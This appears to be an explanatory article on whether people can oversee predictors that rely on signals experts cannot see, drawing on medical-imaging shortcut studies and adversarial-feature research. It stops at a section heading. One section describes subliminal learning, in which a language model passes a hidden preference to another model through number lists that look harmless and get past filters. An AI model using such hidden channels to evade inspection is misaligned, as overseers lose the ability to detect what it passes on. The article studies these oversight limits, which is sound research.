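# Human oversight of machine-learning models that use signals experts cannot perceive

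## What must a person be able to judge to oversee a predictor?

Human oversight of a machine-learning model means that a person monitors its output and has the power to intervene when it goes wrong. Ethical guidelines ask for such oversight, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it for high-risk uses. This assumes that the person can tell when the model has gone wrong. But some models predict from patterns that trained experts do not see in the same image or record, and it is then unclear what the person is checking. Most of the evidence on such patterns comes from medical imaging and may not fully apply to fields such as lending or hiring.

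Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray that software has already scored as probable pneumonia. She sees a hazy patch in the right lung, agrees, and signs the report. The software may have ignored the patch and based its score on the make of the scanner, the hospital, or the patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2022) found that models can predict race from X-rays, which radiologists generally cannot do. If the software used such a signal, her agreement is evidence about this patient but not about the software, which may misjudge the next X-ray for a reason she cannot see.

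The radiologist here is a reviewer, the person responsible for checking a model's output and able to overrule it. What she can check depends on how the software produced its score.

### How a predictor learns

A predictor is a trained model that maps an input, such as an X-ray, to a score or a label. To build one for pneumonia, developers collect many thousands of X-rays, each labeled yes or no. Often nobody looks at the films again to produce those labels. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had people label 405 written radiology reports, trained a text program on them, and used the program to label the rest of a collection of 42,396 X-rays. Training then adjusts the predictor's internal numbers (theirs had 6,963,081) until its scores match the labels as closely as they can, without anyone specifying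 where on the film to look or what pneumonia is.

What it finds instead are signals. A signal is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this a precise form. Write *y* for the label, +1 or −1, and let *f* be a function that turns an input *x* into a number, such as how furry the animal in a photograph is. Scale *f* so that it averages zero with a variance of one. The signal is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* over the data is greater than zero, meaning that *f* tends to be high when the label is +1 and low when it is −1. A simple predictor adds up its signals, each with a weight *w*, plus a constant *b*, and outputs the sign of the total:

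prediction = sign( *b* + Σ *w·f(x)* )

Training picks the weights that make the total agree with the labels, so *f* counts only through its correlation with the label. The formula has no term for whether a person can see *f* or whether *f* has anything to do with disease.

Ilyas and colleagues also showed that signals people cannot see may be enough on their own for a model to learn to classify photographs well. They took a standard collection of small photographs and altered each one, too slightly for a person to notice, until an existing classifier put it in the wrong class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the new collection looks full of wrong labels. A model trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. These were everyday pictures, not medical images, but medical predictors are trained with the same kind of method.

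### Reading an AUC

Researchers usually grade a predictor by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

For example, a predictor might score five patients for pneumonia, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two who have it and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three who do not. There are six pairs of one sick patient and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

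A good AUC means that the predictor ranks cases well, but it doesn't show which signal the predictor used. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of films had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. When they ranked the films by hospital alone, ignoring the images, the AUC was 0.861.

A predictor that knew only which hospital each film came from would score an AUC of roughly 0.86 on this test set, which held 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. Given each hospital's pneumonia rate, about 92% of the pneumonia films come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the rest come from the NIH. If one film is drawn at random from each group, about 73% of the time the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the predictor ranks them correctly. About 25% of the time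 both come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half.

A real predictor can exploit the same fact if the hospital can be identified from the film. Zech and colleagues trained a model to identify it, and the model was right on more than 99.9% of the films from either hospital. To find out whether a pneumonia predictor would use this information, they built training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the predictor scored an AUC of 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from a third source, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. The predictor was not instructed to use the hospital, but doing so was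 the easiest way to match the labels. A shortcut is a signal of this kind, which predicts the label in the data at hand but has no stable link to what the model is meant to detect.

### The reviewer's tasks

A reviewer has to notice that an output is wrong, judge the basis for it, overrule it when necessary, and report a pattern of errors to someone who can fix the predictor. These tasks require quite different information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, covers a similar list for radiologists who use software to help read head scans.

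To notice an error, the reviewer needs a way to judge the answer without relying on the predictor. A radiologist can read the film herself, and she often has information the predictor never received, such as the patient's fever or an earlier scan. If the predictor flags pneumonia but the lungs look clear to her, she can tell that something is wrong without knowing the cause or how the predictor got its score.

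Judging the basis for a prediction is harder than judging the answer. The reviewer has to know which signal changed the score and whether that signal has a stable link to the disease. A hazy patch in the lung has such a link, but the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film does not, even when it leads to the right answer. A reviewer who checks only answers will approve every correct output, including those based on an unreliable signal.

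To overrule a predictor, a person needs power more than knowledge. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. They warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that someone who must click "approve" before anything happens may still not be judging anything.

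To report a pattern, a person needs many cases, the right answers to them, and facts about the patients. No single film supplies these. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can notice many errors and still fail to report a pattern. In its experiment, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with the help of a system that got steadily worse. In the last ten trials every recommendation was wrong, and participants still gave the right answer 58% of the time, so they were rejecting many of the bad recommendations. Yet only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had declined, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

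### Case review and audit

Case review means checking one prediction at a time, using its input and output. An audit checks a model over many cases, using outcomes and group labels. Gaube and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "real-time" and "systemic" oversight. In their radiology example, the reporting radiologist handles the single case, while senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look at results across many cases.

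If a predictor misses 10% of pneumonias in men and 20% in women, a radiologist who catches one missed pneumonia in a woman helps that patient but learns almost nothing about the gap, because each miss looks like any other. Anyone with a spreadsheet of outcomes by sex would find the gap quickly, without looking at an X-ray.

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia predictor on unadjusted data from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test films, but 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH when they scored the hospitals separately. This drop is consistent with the predictor sorting films partly by hospital. Testing on films from new hospitals can reveal similar problems. The COVID-19 predictors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospital systems outside their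 training data.

Baum and Laux note that a person who monitors in real time can change the decision at hand, while periodic review, such as an audit, changes only later ones, unless the organisation holds its outputs back until the review is over. Audits also depend on records that may not exist, which is why Gichoya and colleagues ask for imaging datasets to include patients' self-reported race where possible. Some shortcuts would pass an audit across any number of hospitals. Zech and colleagues describe the risk that a predictor for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) learns to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so the AUC could stay high at all of them while the predictor still missed an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. A radiologist who knew that the score came from the tube would see the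 problem at once, so judging the basis of a prediction can reveal problems that outcome counts miss.

### Why an expert may miss a signal

The chest tube is visible, whereas an imperceptible signal is one that a model can use but trained experts do not detect when looking at the same input. This definition describes what experts do now without explaining why they miss the signal, and the reason greatly affects what anyone can do about it.

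Sometimes a predictor uses a signal that people could see but have not looked for. Zech and colleagues found that a model could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department films from its inpatient films without error in more than 6,000 films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films in inverted colours, with distinctive text on them. Anyone could see the inversion and the text, but the researchers noticed them only when they went through the images by hand. An overseer can find such signals with little effort by looking at the films and asking what differs between the groups that the predictor separates.

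The signal may also be one that experts could learn to perceive but have not been taught. A first-year student sees grey smudges where a radiologist sees pneumonia, because the radiologist has had years of practice on labelled examples with a teacher's corrections. Similar training might work for some of the signals that predictors use. If so, experts should take a course in recognizing them, and the course should be judged by whether they score better afterwards on films they have not seen.

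The remaining possibility is that human vision or memory cannot pick up the signal. It might be a difference in brightness too small to see, or a slight tendency across thousands of records, more than anyone could remember. Gichoya and colleagues filtered some X-rays so heavily that their radiologists could not tell the images were X-rays, yet models could still predict race from them. Training the reviewer will not help her perceive such a signal. She would need an instrument that measures and displays it, or a form of oversight that does not require her to see it.

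When a panel of radiologists scores no better than chance, that result alone does not show whether the signal is beyond the limits of human vision or the radiologists have never practiced detecting it.

### The argument

Gichoya and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from their finding. If a model relied on race and made race-specific errors, they write, radiologists "would not be able to tell", and human oversight is therefore "of limited use" against the problem. Generalised beyond race, to any imperceptible signal, the argument runs:

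1. The predictor uses a signal that the reviewer cannot perceive.
2. So the reviewer cannot judge the ground for the output.
3. So the reviewer cannot catch the errors that come from that signal.

Each line needs evidence, and of a different sort.

The opening premise is that models can detect things in an input that experts cannot, and that a predictor built for an ordinary purpose, such as finding pneumonia, relies on them. These are separate claims. Race is a hidden attribute here, a fact about the person that the model can infer from the input and the reviewer cannot. A model that predicts race when researchers train it to do so may or may not use race when they train it to find pneumonia. Gichoya and colleagues say that their own work established no new racial disparities in performance. They relied on earlier studies for evidence of such disparities.

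The argument that experts cannot judge what they cannot perceive holds only if perception is the only way to know what a prediction is based on. It would fail if experts could learn to see the signal, or if an explanation method (a procedure that produces a human-readable account of a model's prediction) could reliably identify it for them. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer does not need perfect knowledge, only enough to reduce the risk. For example, a radiologist who has heard that the predictor relies on scanner type could discount its scores on portable films without seeing the difference herself.

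The weakest inference in the argument seems to be that a reviewer who cannot judge the basis for a prediction cannot catch its errors. A reviewer who can reach the answer independently can reject a wrong output without knowing what caused it. Participants in the heart-sound experiment did so more than half the time when every recommendation was wrong. The inference is much stronger when the reviewer cannot reach the answer independently, as when a predictor estimates a patient's future risk of disease from a scan that looks normal to her and the outcome is years away. It also applies only to the review of individual cases. Someone who audits the predictor can find that it fails more often for one group than another and take it out of use without identifying the signal.

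## What have models detected that experts could not?

The evidence that models can detect characteristics such as race and sex from medical images is strong, but the evidence that experts can't is weaker than the wording of some of the papers suggests.

### Race from X-rays and scans

Gichoya and colleagues asked whether a model could tell a patient's self-reported race from a medical image alone. They treat race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. Radiologists knew of no obvious sign of it on an X-ray.

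The main experiments used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections, which were MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital (53,073 patients), CheXpert, from Stanford (65,400 patients), and one from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518 patients). The researchers trained standard image-recognition networks to predict race, using one collection at a time. They tested each network on X-rays held back from the same collection (internal validation) and on the other two collections (external validation). For each racial group, they calculated an AUC, which measures how well the network separates that group's X-rays from those of the other two groups.

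AUCs ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on held-back films and from 0.91 to 0.98 on the other collections. The lowest were for Asian patients at Emory, who made up less than 4% of that collection. A network trained on chest CT scans from 512 patients scored 0.96 on held-back patients, and 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources. AUCs were about 0.9 for hand and neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms, all without external tests. According to the article's abstract, performance held up under external validation, with ranges of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for CT, and 0.81 for mammograms, but the 0.99, the 0.96 and the 0.81 all come from internal tests.

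The race models still performed very well on external data. Unlike the pneumonia predictor, which learned to use the hospital as a shortcut, they lost only a few points, so they can't have been relying mainly on one hospital's habits. These results don't show whether the way technicians take the images plays some part.

Gichoya and colleagues mention two earlier models that did not identify race well. A knee X-ray model for arthritis could not identify it, and a model trained by Jabbour and colleagues scored only 0.66 for race on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya's team suggests that the second result may come from the training method, since Jabbour's team trained the model first on other collections and then adjusted only its last layers to the new X-rays. Gichoya's team could not check this because they had no access to those X-rays.

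### Explanations that fell short

If Black and White patients differ on average in build or in the diseases they have, a model might infer race from those differences. The researchers tested this by giving models data on these traits without the image. If body-mass index explained the predictions, a model given only body-mass index should do nearly as well as one given the image.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
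|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| The mammogram | 0.81 |
| The chest X-ray (internal tests) | 0.97 to 0.99 |

They also held some of these factors constant. Among patients of similar build, the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. On films labelled "no finding", where disease should provide few clues, it was 0.91 to 0.95. When they capped image brightness at 60%, which removes much of the detail in bone, the AUC for Black patients was 0.96 on the Boston films and 0.945 on the Stanford ones.

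These tests rule out less than they seem to. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are, so a model could use aspects of build that the index doesn't capture. Disease labels are similarly coarse. Gichoya and colleagues accept that several such features together could account for part of the result. The AUC fell to 0.75 after training on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases, which hints that disease contributes. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding films, and the smaller training set might explain the drop just as well.

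### Looking for the signal in the image

If the signal had a location, someone could point it out to a radiologist. The researchers looked for one at different levels of detail and in different parts of the image.

To test the role of coarseness, the researchers applied low-pass and high-pass filters separately to the Boston films and trained new models on the results. Any image is a sum of waves, with broad waves forming the general pattern of light and dark and narrow ones forming fine texture. A Fourier transform separates the waves and lays them out on a plane, with broad ones at the centre and narrow ones further out. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves inside a circle of a chosen diameter around the centre, which blurs the film. A high-pass filter keeps only the waves outside the circle, which leaves texture and removes the anatomy.

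With the low-pass filter, performance fell badly only when the circle's diameter shrank to about 10, which reduces the film to a blur. With the high-pass filter, it stayed high up to a diameter of 100, well after the anatomy had become unrecognisable. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also tested images that kept only one narrow ring of the frequency plane. Five of six neighbouring rings gave AUCs of 0.84 to 0.87 for White patients, and the outermost gave 0.75. The signal is therefore present in the broad shapes, the fine texture and most of the detail in between.

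Shrinking the films did not remove the signal either. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels or more, and Banerjee and colleagues still report 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 by 4 pixels, where each image is just sixteen grey squares.

To locate the signal, the researchers divided each film into a grid of nine patches. Blanking out any one patch made almost no difference. Gichoya and colleagues describe the results of training on a single patch as almost identical to those from the whole film "in most cases". But in the preprint, the single-patch figures range from 0.88 for the top middle patch to 0.60 for the bottom middle one, compared with roughly 0.91 for eight patches.

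The study also used saliency maps, heat maps laid over an image to show which parts contributed most to a model's output. Covering the hottest regions lowered the AUC, in the worst case to 0.67. This large drop shows that those regions carried some of the signal, but a fair amount remained elsewhere.

Most of these tests used a new model trained on the damaged films. They show that a model can find race in a blurred film or in one corner of it, but not that the original model used the information there. The test that covered the hot regions is an exception, because it used a model trained on whole films. The tests do establish that the information is highly redundant. Nobody could remove it by cropping or blurring without ruining the film for diagnosis, or teach radiologists to check for it by telling them where to look.

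### Did anyone ask the radiologists?

Gichoya and colleagues' conclusion about human oversight depends on radiologists being unable to identify race from the images the models used. But neither the experiments they list nor the preprint's supplement includes a test in which radiologists tried. Five radiologists did examine saliency maps for a pattern that might explain the models' predictions, and they found none.

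The claim rests instead on what the article calls a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that the task is almost impossible. The claim's wording softened from "is not possible for human experts" in the preprint to "generally not understood to be possible" in the published article.

Later papers have been less careful. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, cite the preprint for the statement that expert radiologists were "completely unable" to infer race from these images. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words how two sets of X-rays differ, repeats that clinicians are unable to do this, though it adds that they are not trained to. Its researchers trained a different type of network on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients, and used the method to look for what separated the groups. They attributed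 most of the network's ability to non-biological differences between the images, but Gichoya and colleagues had looked for such an explanation and found none.

Radiologists probably can't identify a patient's race well from an X-ray. People have been reading X-rays for over a century, and if race were easy to see on them, someone would have noticed. But this study didn't measure how well radiologists do, so it doesn't show whether they do better than chance. Radiologists also don't routinely know a patient's race when they read an X-ray, so they have had little chance to learn the task, even if it is learnable.

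### Sex from photographs of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. About a sixth of the patients came from UK Biobank, a British study of volunteers aged 40 to 69, and the rest from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

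The model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on both 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The British patients were mostly White and mostly free of diabetes, while the American ones were mostly Hispanic and mostly diabetic, and the American clinics used several makes of camera. A signal that works equally well in both groups is unlikely to be specific to one population. However, both groups came from programmes that had also supplied training photographs, so this was an easier test than testing on photographs from an unfamiliar hospital.

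The networks did less well on other attributes. Their age estimates in the British group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the mean age for everyone. The AUC for smoking was 0.71. Their estimates of body-mass index were barely better than guessing the average.

Poplin and colleagues wanted a cheap way to estimate the risk of heart disease. A network given only the photograph predicted major heart events over the next five years with an AUC of 0.70, against 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. The test group had only 150 such events, so neither figure is precise. Even so, an imperceptible signal can be a real sign of disease, and a reviewer who rejected every prediction she couldn't trace to something visible would reject some good ones.

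Poplin and colleagues describe these attributes as ones that nobody had thought were "present or quantifiable" in retinal images. As with race, this describes what the profession knew. Ophthalmologists in the study examined 100 images overlaid with heat maps and, without knowing what the model was predicting, noted which part of the eye each map highlighted. For sex, it was mainly the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but the location doesn't show how men's optic discs differ from women's. The paper reports no test in which ophthalmologists guessed a patient's sex, with or without practice.

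Besides race and sex, models have detected other information that experts could not. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predict a patient's reported pain from a knee X-ray.

### Race from nursing notes

A model that reads text should be easier to oversee than one that reads X-rays, because a doctor can read every word the model gets. Adam and colleagues tested this with nurses' notes from hospital stays. They used 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients in Boston and about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. All the patients had reported their race as Black or White.

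To remove explicit mentions of race, the researchers first trained a simple model to predict race from word counts, went through its most predictive words by hand, and deleted those that named a race, such as "Caucasian" or "African-American". At Columbia they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names. Then they trained new models on what was left. The best reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia.

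In this case, some of the signals the models used are known. Words for asthma, high blood pressure and sickle-cell disease pointed towards Black patients, who have these conditions more often. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed towards White patients, and Adam and colleagues worry that this reflects nurses missing skin damage on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients had a note that mentioned a husband. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.73. Much of the signal therefore comes from a large number of less predictive words.

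Physicians can read these words, but they can't tell from a single note that "husband," for example, appears somewhat more often in White patients' notes. That pattern exists across thousands of notes, and a table of word counts shows it immediately.

Adam and colleagues did test people. They gave 42 physicians ten notes, five from Black patients and five from White patients, and asked them to guess each patient's race and rate their certainty. The physicians were right in 54% of their 420 answers, and they called about three quarters of the answers complete guesses. Of the 43 answers given with "some idea" of the patient's race, only 40% were correct. The physicians answered "White" for White patients 70% of the time and for Black patients about 63% of the time, so they mostly guessed White and hardly distinguished the two groups.

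The models' 0.83 and the physicians' near-chance result come from different tests. The best models pooled all of a patient's notes, an average of about 24 in Boston, while the physicians saw one note per patient. The researchers also chose the ten notes to include four that a model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided. On those ten notes the model did no better than chance, slightly worse than the physicians' 54%. Notes that a model gets wrong may also be unusually misleading for a person. The experiment shows that physicians do badly on single notes, some of them atypical, but it did not test how they would do with all the notes from a stay.

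The researchers also simulated how a model could use the leftover signal. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition, and invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients. A model trained on these decisions, with the redacted notes and the condition as input, reproduced about a third of the bias. When the invented treatment rate was 30 percentage points lower for Black patients, the model recommended treatment for them at a rate nearly 10 points lower. Because the decisions were invented, the simulation shows that this can happen but isn't evidence that any hospital's model behaves this way.

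### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

The most extreme case comes from language models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download.

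The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves some animal, say wolves, and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. An automatic filter removes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the separators between them. The researchers use 10,000 of the lists that pass to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model that is not given the instruction about wolves. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

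Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training only on numbers, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers in the strongest run with the model's standard set-up.

Cloud and colleagues thought the preference transferred because the teacher and student had the same starting weights, the internal numbers a model has before the new training begins. When the starting weights match, each training step that brings the student's number lists closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. Those weights also produce the student's answers about animals, so it picks up the teacher's preference. This would not be expected in a student with different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started independently.

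In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires teacher and student to share weights, and found that sharing them helps greatly but is not necessary. They trained many students with different settings, along with control students that learned from an unbiased model's numbers, and counted how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did. With the Pythia models (a family of small language models built for research), 97% of students did so when teacher and student were the same model, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

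Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead, but not when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained, although Tang and colleagues did find it in a small Pythia model. The effect also depends on the wording around the question. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction. Someone who tested the student under slightly different conditions could therefore easily miss the effect.

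The lists are hard to oversee because a reader could learn so little from them. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes such data as innocuous-looking to both people and other language models. Tang and colleagues show why counting the numbers might reveal more than reading the lists. They tallied how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then built fake lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. The fake lists had no order or pattern to find, yet in the Pythia models they still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, another open family, the share was only 5% to 36%, and earlier work on chat models had found that similar scrambling removed most of the effect, so frequencies clearly don't account for all of it.

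Where frequencies do matter, an inspector could compare the frequencies in the teacher's lists with those in an unbiased model's lists and see that they differ. She still wouldn't know that the difference has anything to do with wolves. In the experiments, the only way to find that out is to train a student on the lists and ask it questions.

### How firmly was human inability measured?

| Case | Result for the model | Task given to people | Result for people |
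|---|---|---|---|
| Race from chest X-rays (Gichoya and colleagues) | AUC 0.91 to 0.98 on other collections | Examine saliency maps | No guesses of race |
| Sex from retinal photographs (Poplin and colleagues) | AUC 0.97 | Say which part of the eye the heat map picks out | No guesses of sex |
| Race from nursing notes (Adam and colleagues) | AUC 0.83 and 0.78, all notes pooled | Guess race from ten single notes | 54% correct |
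| Animal preference from number lists (Nief and colleagues) | Wolf answers up from 8.9% to 50.4% | None, an automatic filter checked the lists | None |

A better test would not be hard to run. Experts and the model would get the same randomly drawn inputs and be scored the same way. Suppose a radiologist looks at 100 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from White patients, and guesses the race for each. If she cannot tell, she will get between about 40 and 60 right 95% of the time. If she gets 65, she is probably detecting some sign of race. A model with an AUC of 0.97 would get roughly 90, assuming its scores for each group follow a bell curve. She should then practise on X-rays with the answers supplied and try again on new ones.

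It may not matter much for case review whether she scores 50 or 65. Even if she could tell a patient's race from the film every time, she still wouldn't know whether the pneumonia score depended on it.

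## What are these signals, and can anyone tell a real one from an artefact?

Many imperceptible signals are probably sums of tiny differences spread across the whole image, each too weak for a person to notice. Some of these differences come from the patient's body, and others from the machine, the hospital or the way a technician took the picture. Neither the model's accuracy nor a close look at the image shows which kind the model is using. To tell a real sign of disease from an artefact, someone has to know where the images came from and test whether the signal depends on that.

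### How weak cues add up

Suppose the average brightness of chest X-rays differs between two groups of patients at 700 places, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients within a group vary) at each place. Ranking patients by the brightness at one place gives an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the places vary independently, ranking patients by the total over all 700 gives about 0.97. Adding up the places makes the gap between the groups 700 times larger but the random variation only about 26 times larger (the square root of 700), because highs in some places partly cancel lows in others.

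A radiologist looking at any one of these places would see nothing, because the ordinary variation between patients is ten times the gap. To use the signal, she would have to measure every place and add up the results, which is roughly what a predictor does with its weights. The signal is harder to extract from real X-rays than in this example, because neighbouring places tend to brighten and darken together, so each one adds less information. But real X-rays also have far more places to measure. The largest images in the resolution tests by Gichoya and colleagues were 320 by 320 pixels, or 102,400 in all.

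Removing a ninth of the 700 places in the example lowers the AUC only from 0.97 to 0.96. Gichoya's team likewise saw almost no change in the race signal when they blanked out a ninth of each film. This similarity doesn't prove that the race signal works the same way, but the example shows that a signal can be strong without being concentrated in one place.

A signal can also be in the fine texture, or grain, of an image. A model can compare the values of neighbouring pixels across the whole image, while a radiologist ignores the grain and looks at the anatomy. The grain depends on the patient's tissue, the detector, the exposure and the software that sharpens the picture, so a texture signal could come from either the patient or the equipment.

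A model can sometimes pick out COVID-19 X-rays from the effects of the equipment alone. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether a model could separate COVID-19 X-rays from others using only image sharpness or contrast. It could in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A radiologist might notice that one film looks softer than another, but she would have no reason to connect this with COVID-19. The connection can arise when researchers take the positive films from one source and the negative films from another, a practice that *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes as close to the worst case.

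### Useful signals and robust signals

Ilyas and colleagues distinguish signals that survive small changes to the input from signals that don't. As before, a signal *f* is useful if its average agreement with the label, *y·f(x)*, is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful even after an adversary has made the most harmful small change to each input:

average of [ lowest value of *y·f(x + δ)* over all allowed *δ* ] > 0

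Here *δ* is a change to the input, such as a slight brightening of some pixels. A change is allowed if it stays below a set size, which researchers usually choose so that a person would not notice the difference. A useful signal that fails the test is non-robust.

The sum of 700 weak cues is a non-robust signal. If *f* is the total brightness, scaled as the definition requires, the average of *y·f(x)* is about 0.80. Suppose an adversary shifts the brightness at every place by a tenth of a standard deviation in the wrong direction. Each shift is too small to see, but together they swap the two groups' average totals, so 0.80 becomes −0.80 and the signal points to the wrong answer. A single hazy patch that separated the groups equally well would also start at 0.80, but the same shift would lower that average only to about 0.74.

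This is why a model can fail on an image that looks unchanged to a person. Ilyas and colleagues regard the failure as partly a human matter, because training rewards any signal that predicts the label, and whether a signal counts as robust depends on which changes people consider small.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The main evidence that non-robust signals are useful is the experiment from the first section. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs to fool an existing classifier, relabelled them with the classifier's wrong answers, and trained a new model on them. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

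In one version, the researchers chose each photograph's wrong class at random. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" or "ship", so the visible dog was almost useless for predicting the label. The new model still classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original photographs.

In a stricter version, the wrong class followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The visible dog then predicted the label "cat" perfectly during training, and a model that relied on it would call real dogs cats in the test. The new model was still right 43.7% of the time, far above guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes. On a set of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9% for the random version, 64.4% for the fixed rule and 96.6% for ordinary training.

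The researchers also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust signals. As a filter, they used a robust model, one trained on images altered to fool it. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the robust model's internal numbers matched those for the original. Small changes could not easily fool a model trained in the ordinary way on the new images. The weakness therefore lay partly in the data, and a suitable filter could remove some of it.

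Separately trained models also tend to pick up the same non-robust signals. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs. The better a design learned from them, the more often images made to fool the original classifier also fooled models of that design trained on unaltered photographs. So when two separately trained models agree about an image, they may both be using the same invisible pattern, which makes their agreement a weak check.

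### What the critics disputed

Visible features may account for part of the 63.3% in the random version of the experiment. Gabriel Goh showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that the small alterations can make these features slightly predictive of the new label. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the fixed-rule version controls for it, since any visible feature there points to the wrong answer. The 43.7% from that version is therefore the safer figure.

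In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran built altered images that fool one model but not others, and a new model trained on them learns nothing useful. These images exploit a quirk of one model rather than a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that such images exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts both explanations, separating images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular model's weights.

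Another objection is that non-robust features may be less useful than ordinary ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were equally useful, a model should be able to learn a good general description of images from them alone. The paper concludes that they are not real features in this sense. Like a shortcut, a signal could help with one task under one kind of training and be of little use for anything else.

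None of these objections overturns the basic result. But the experiment doesn't measure how much a normally trained model depends on invisible patterns, because the researchers used a classifier to strengthen them in every photograph.

It also doesn't show that the patterns are artefacts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A model that relied on a few pixels of the nose would be easy to fool, even though the nose is part of the dog. Conversely, the metal token in the corner of an X-ray is easy to see, and a small change in brightness would not hide it, yet it has nothing to do with pneumonia. So a reviewer can't use a test of robustness to determine whether a signal is real.

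### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

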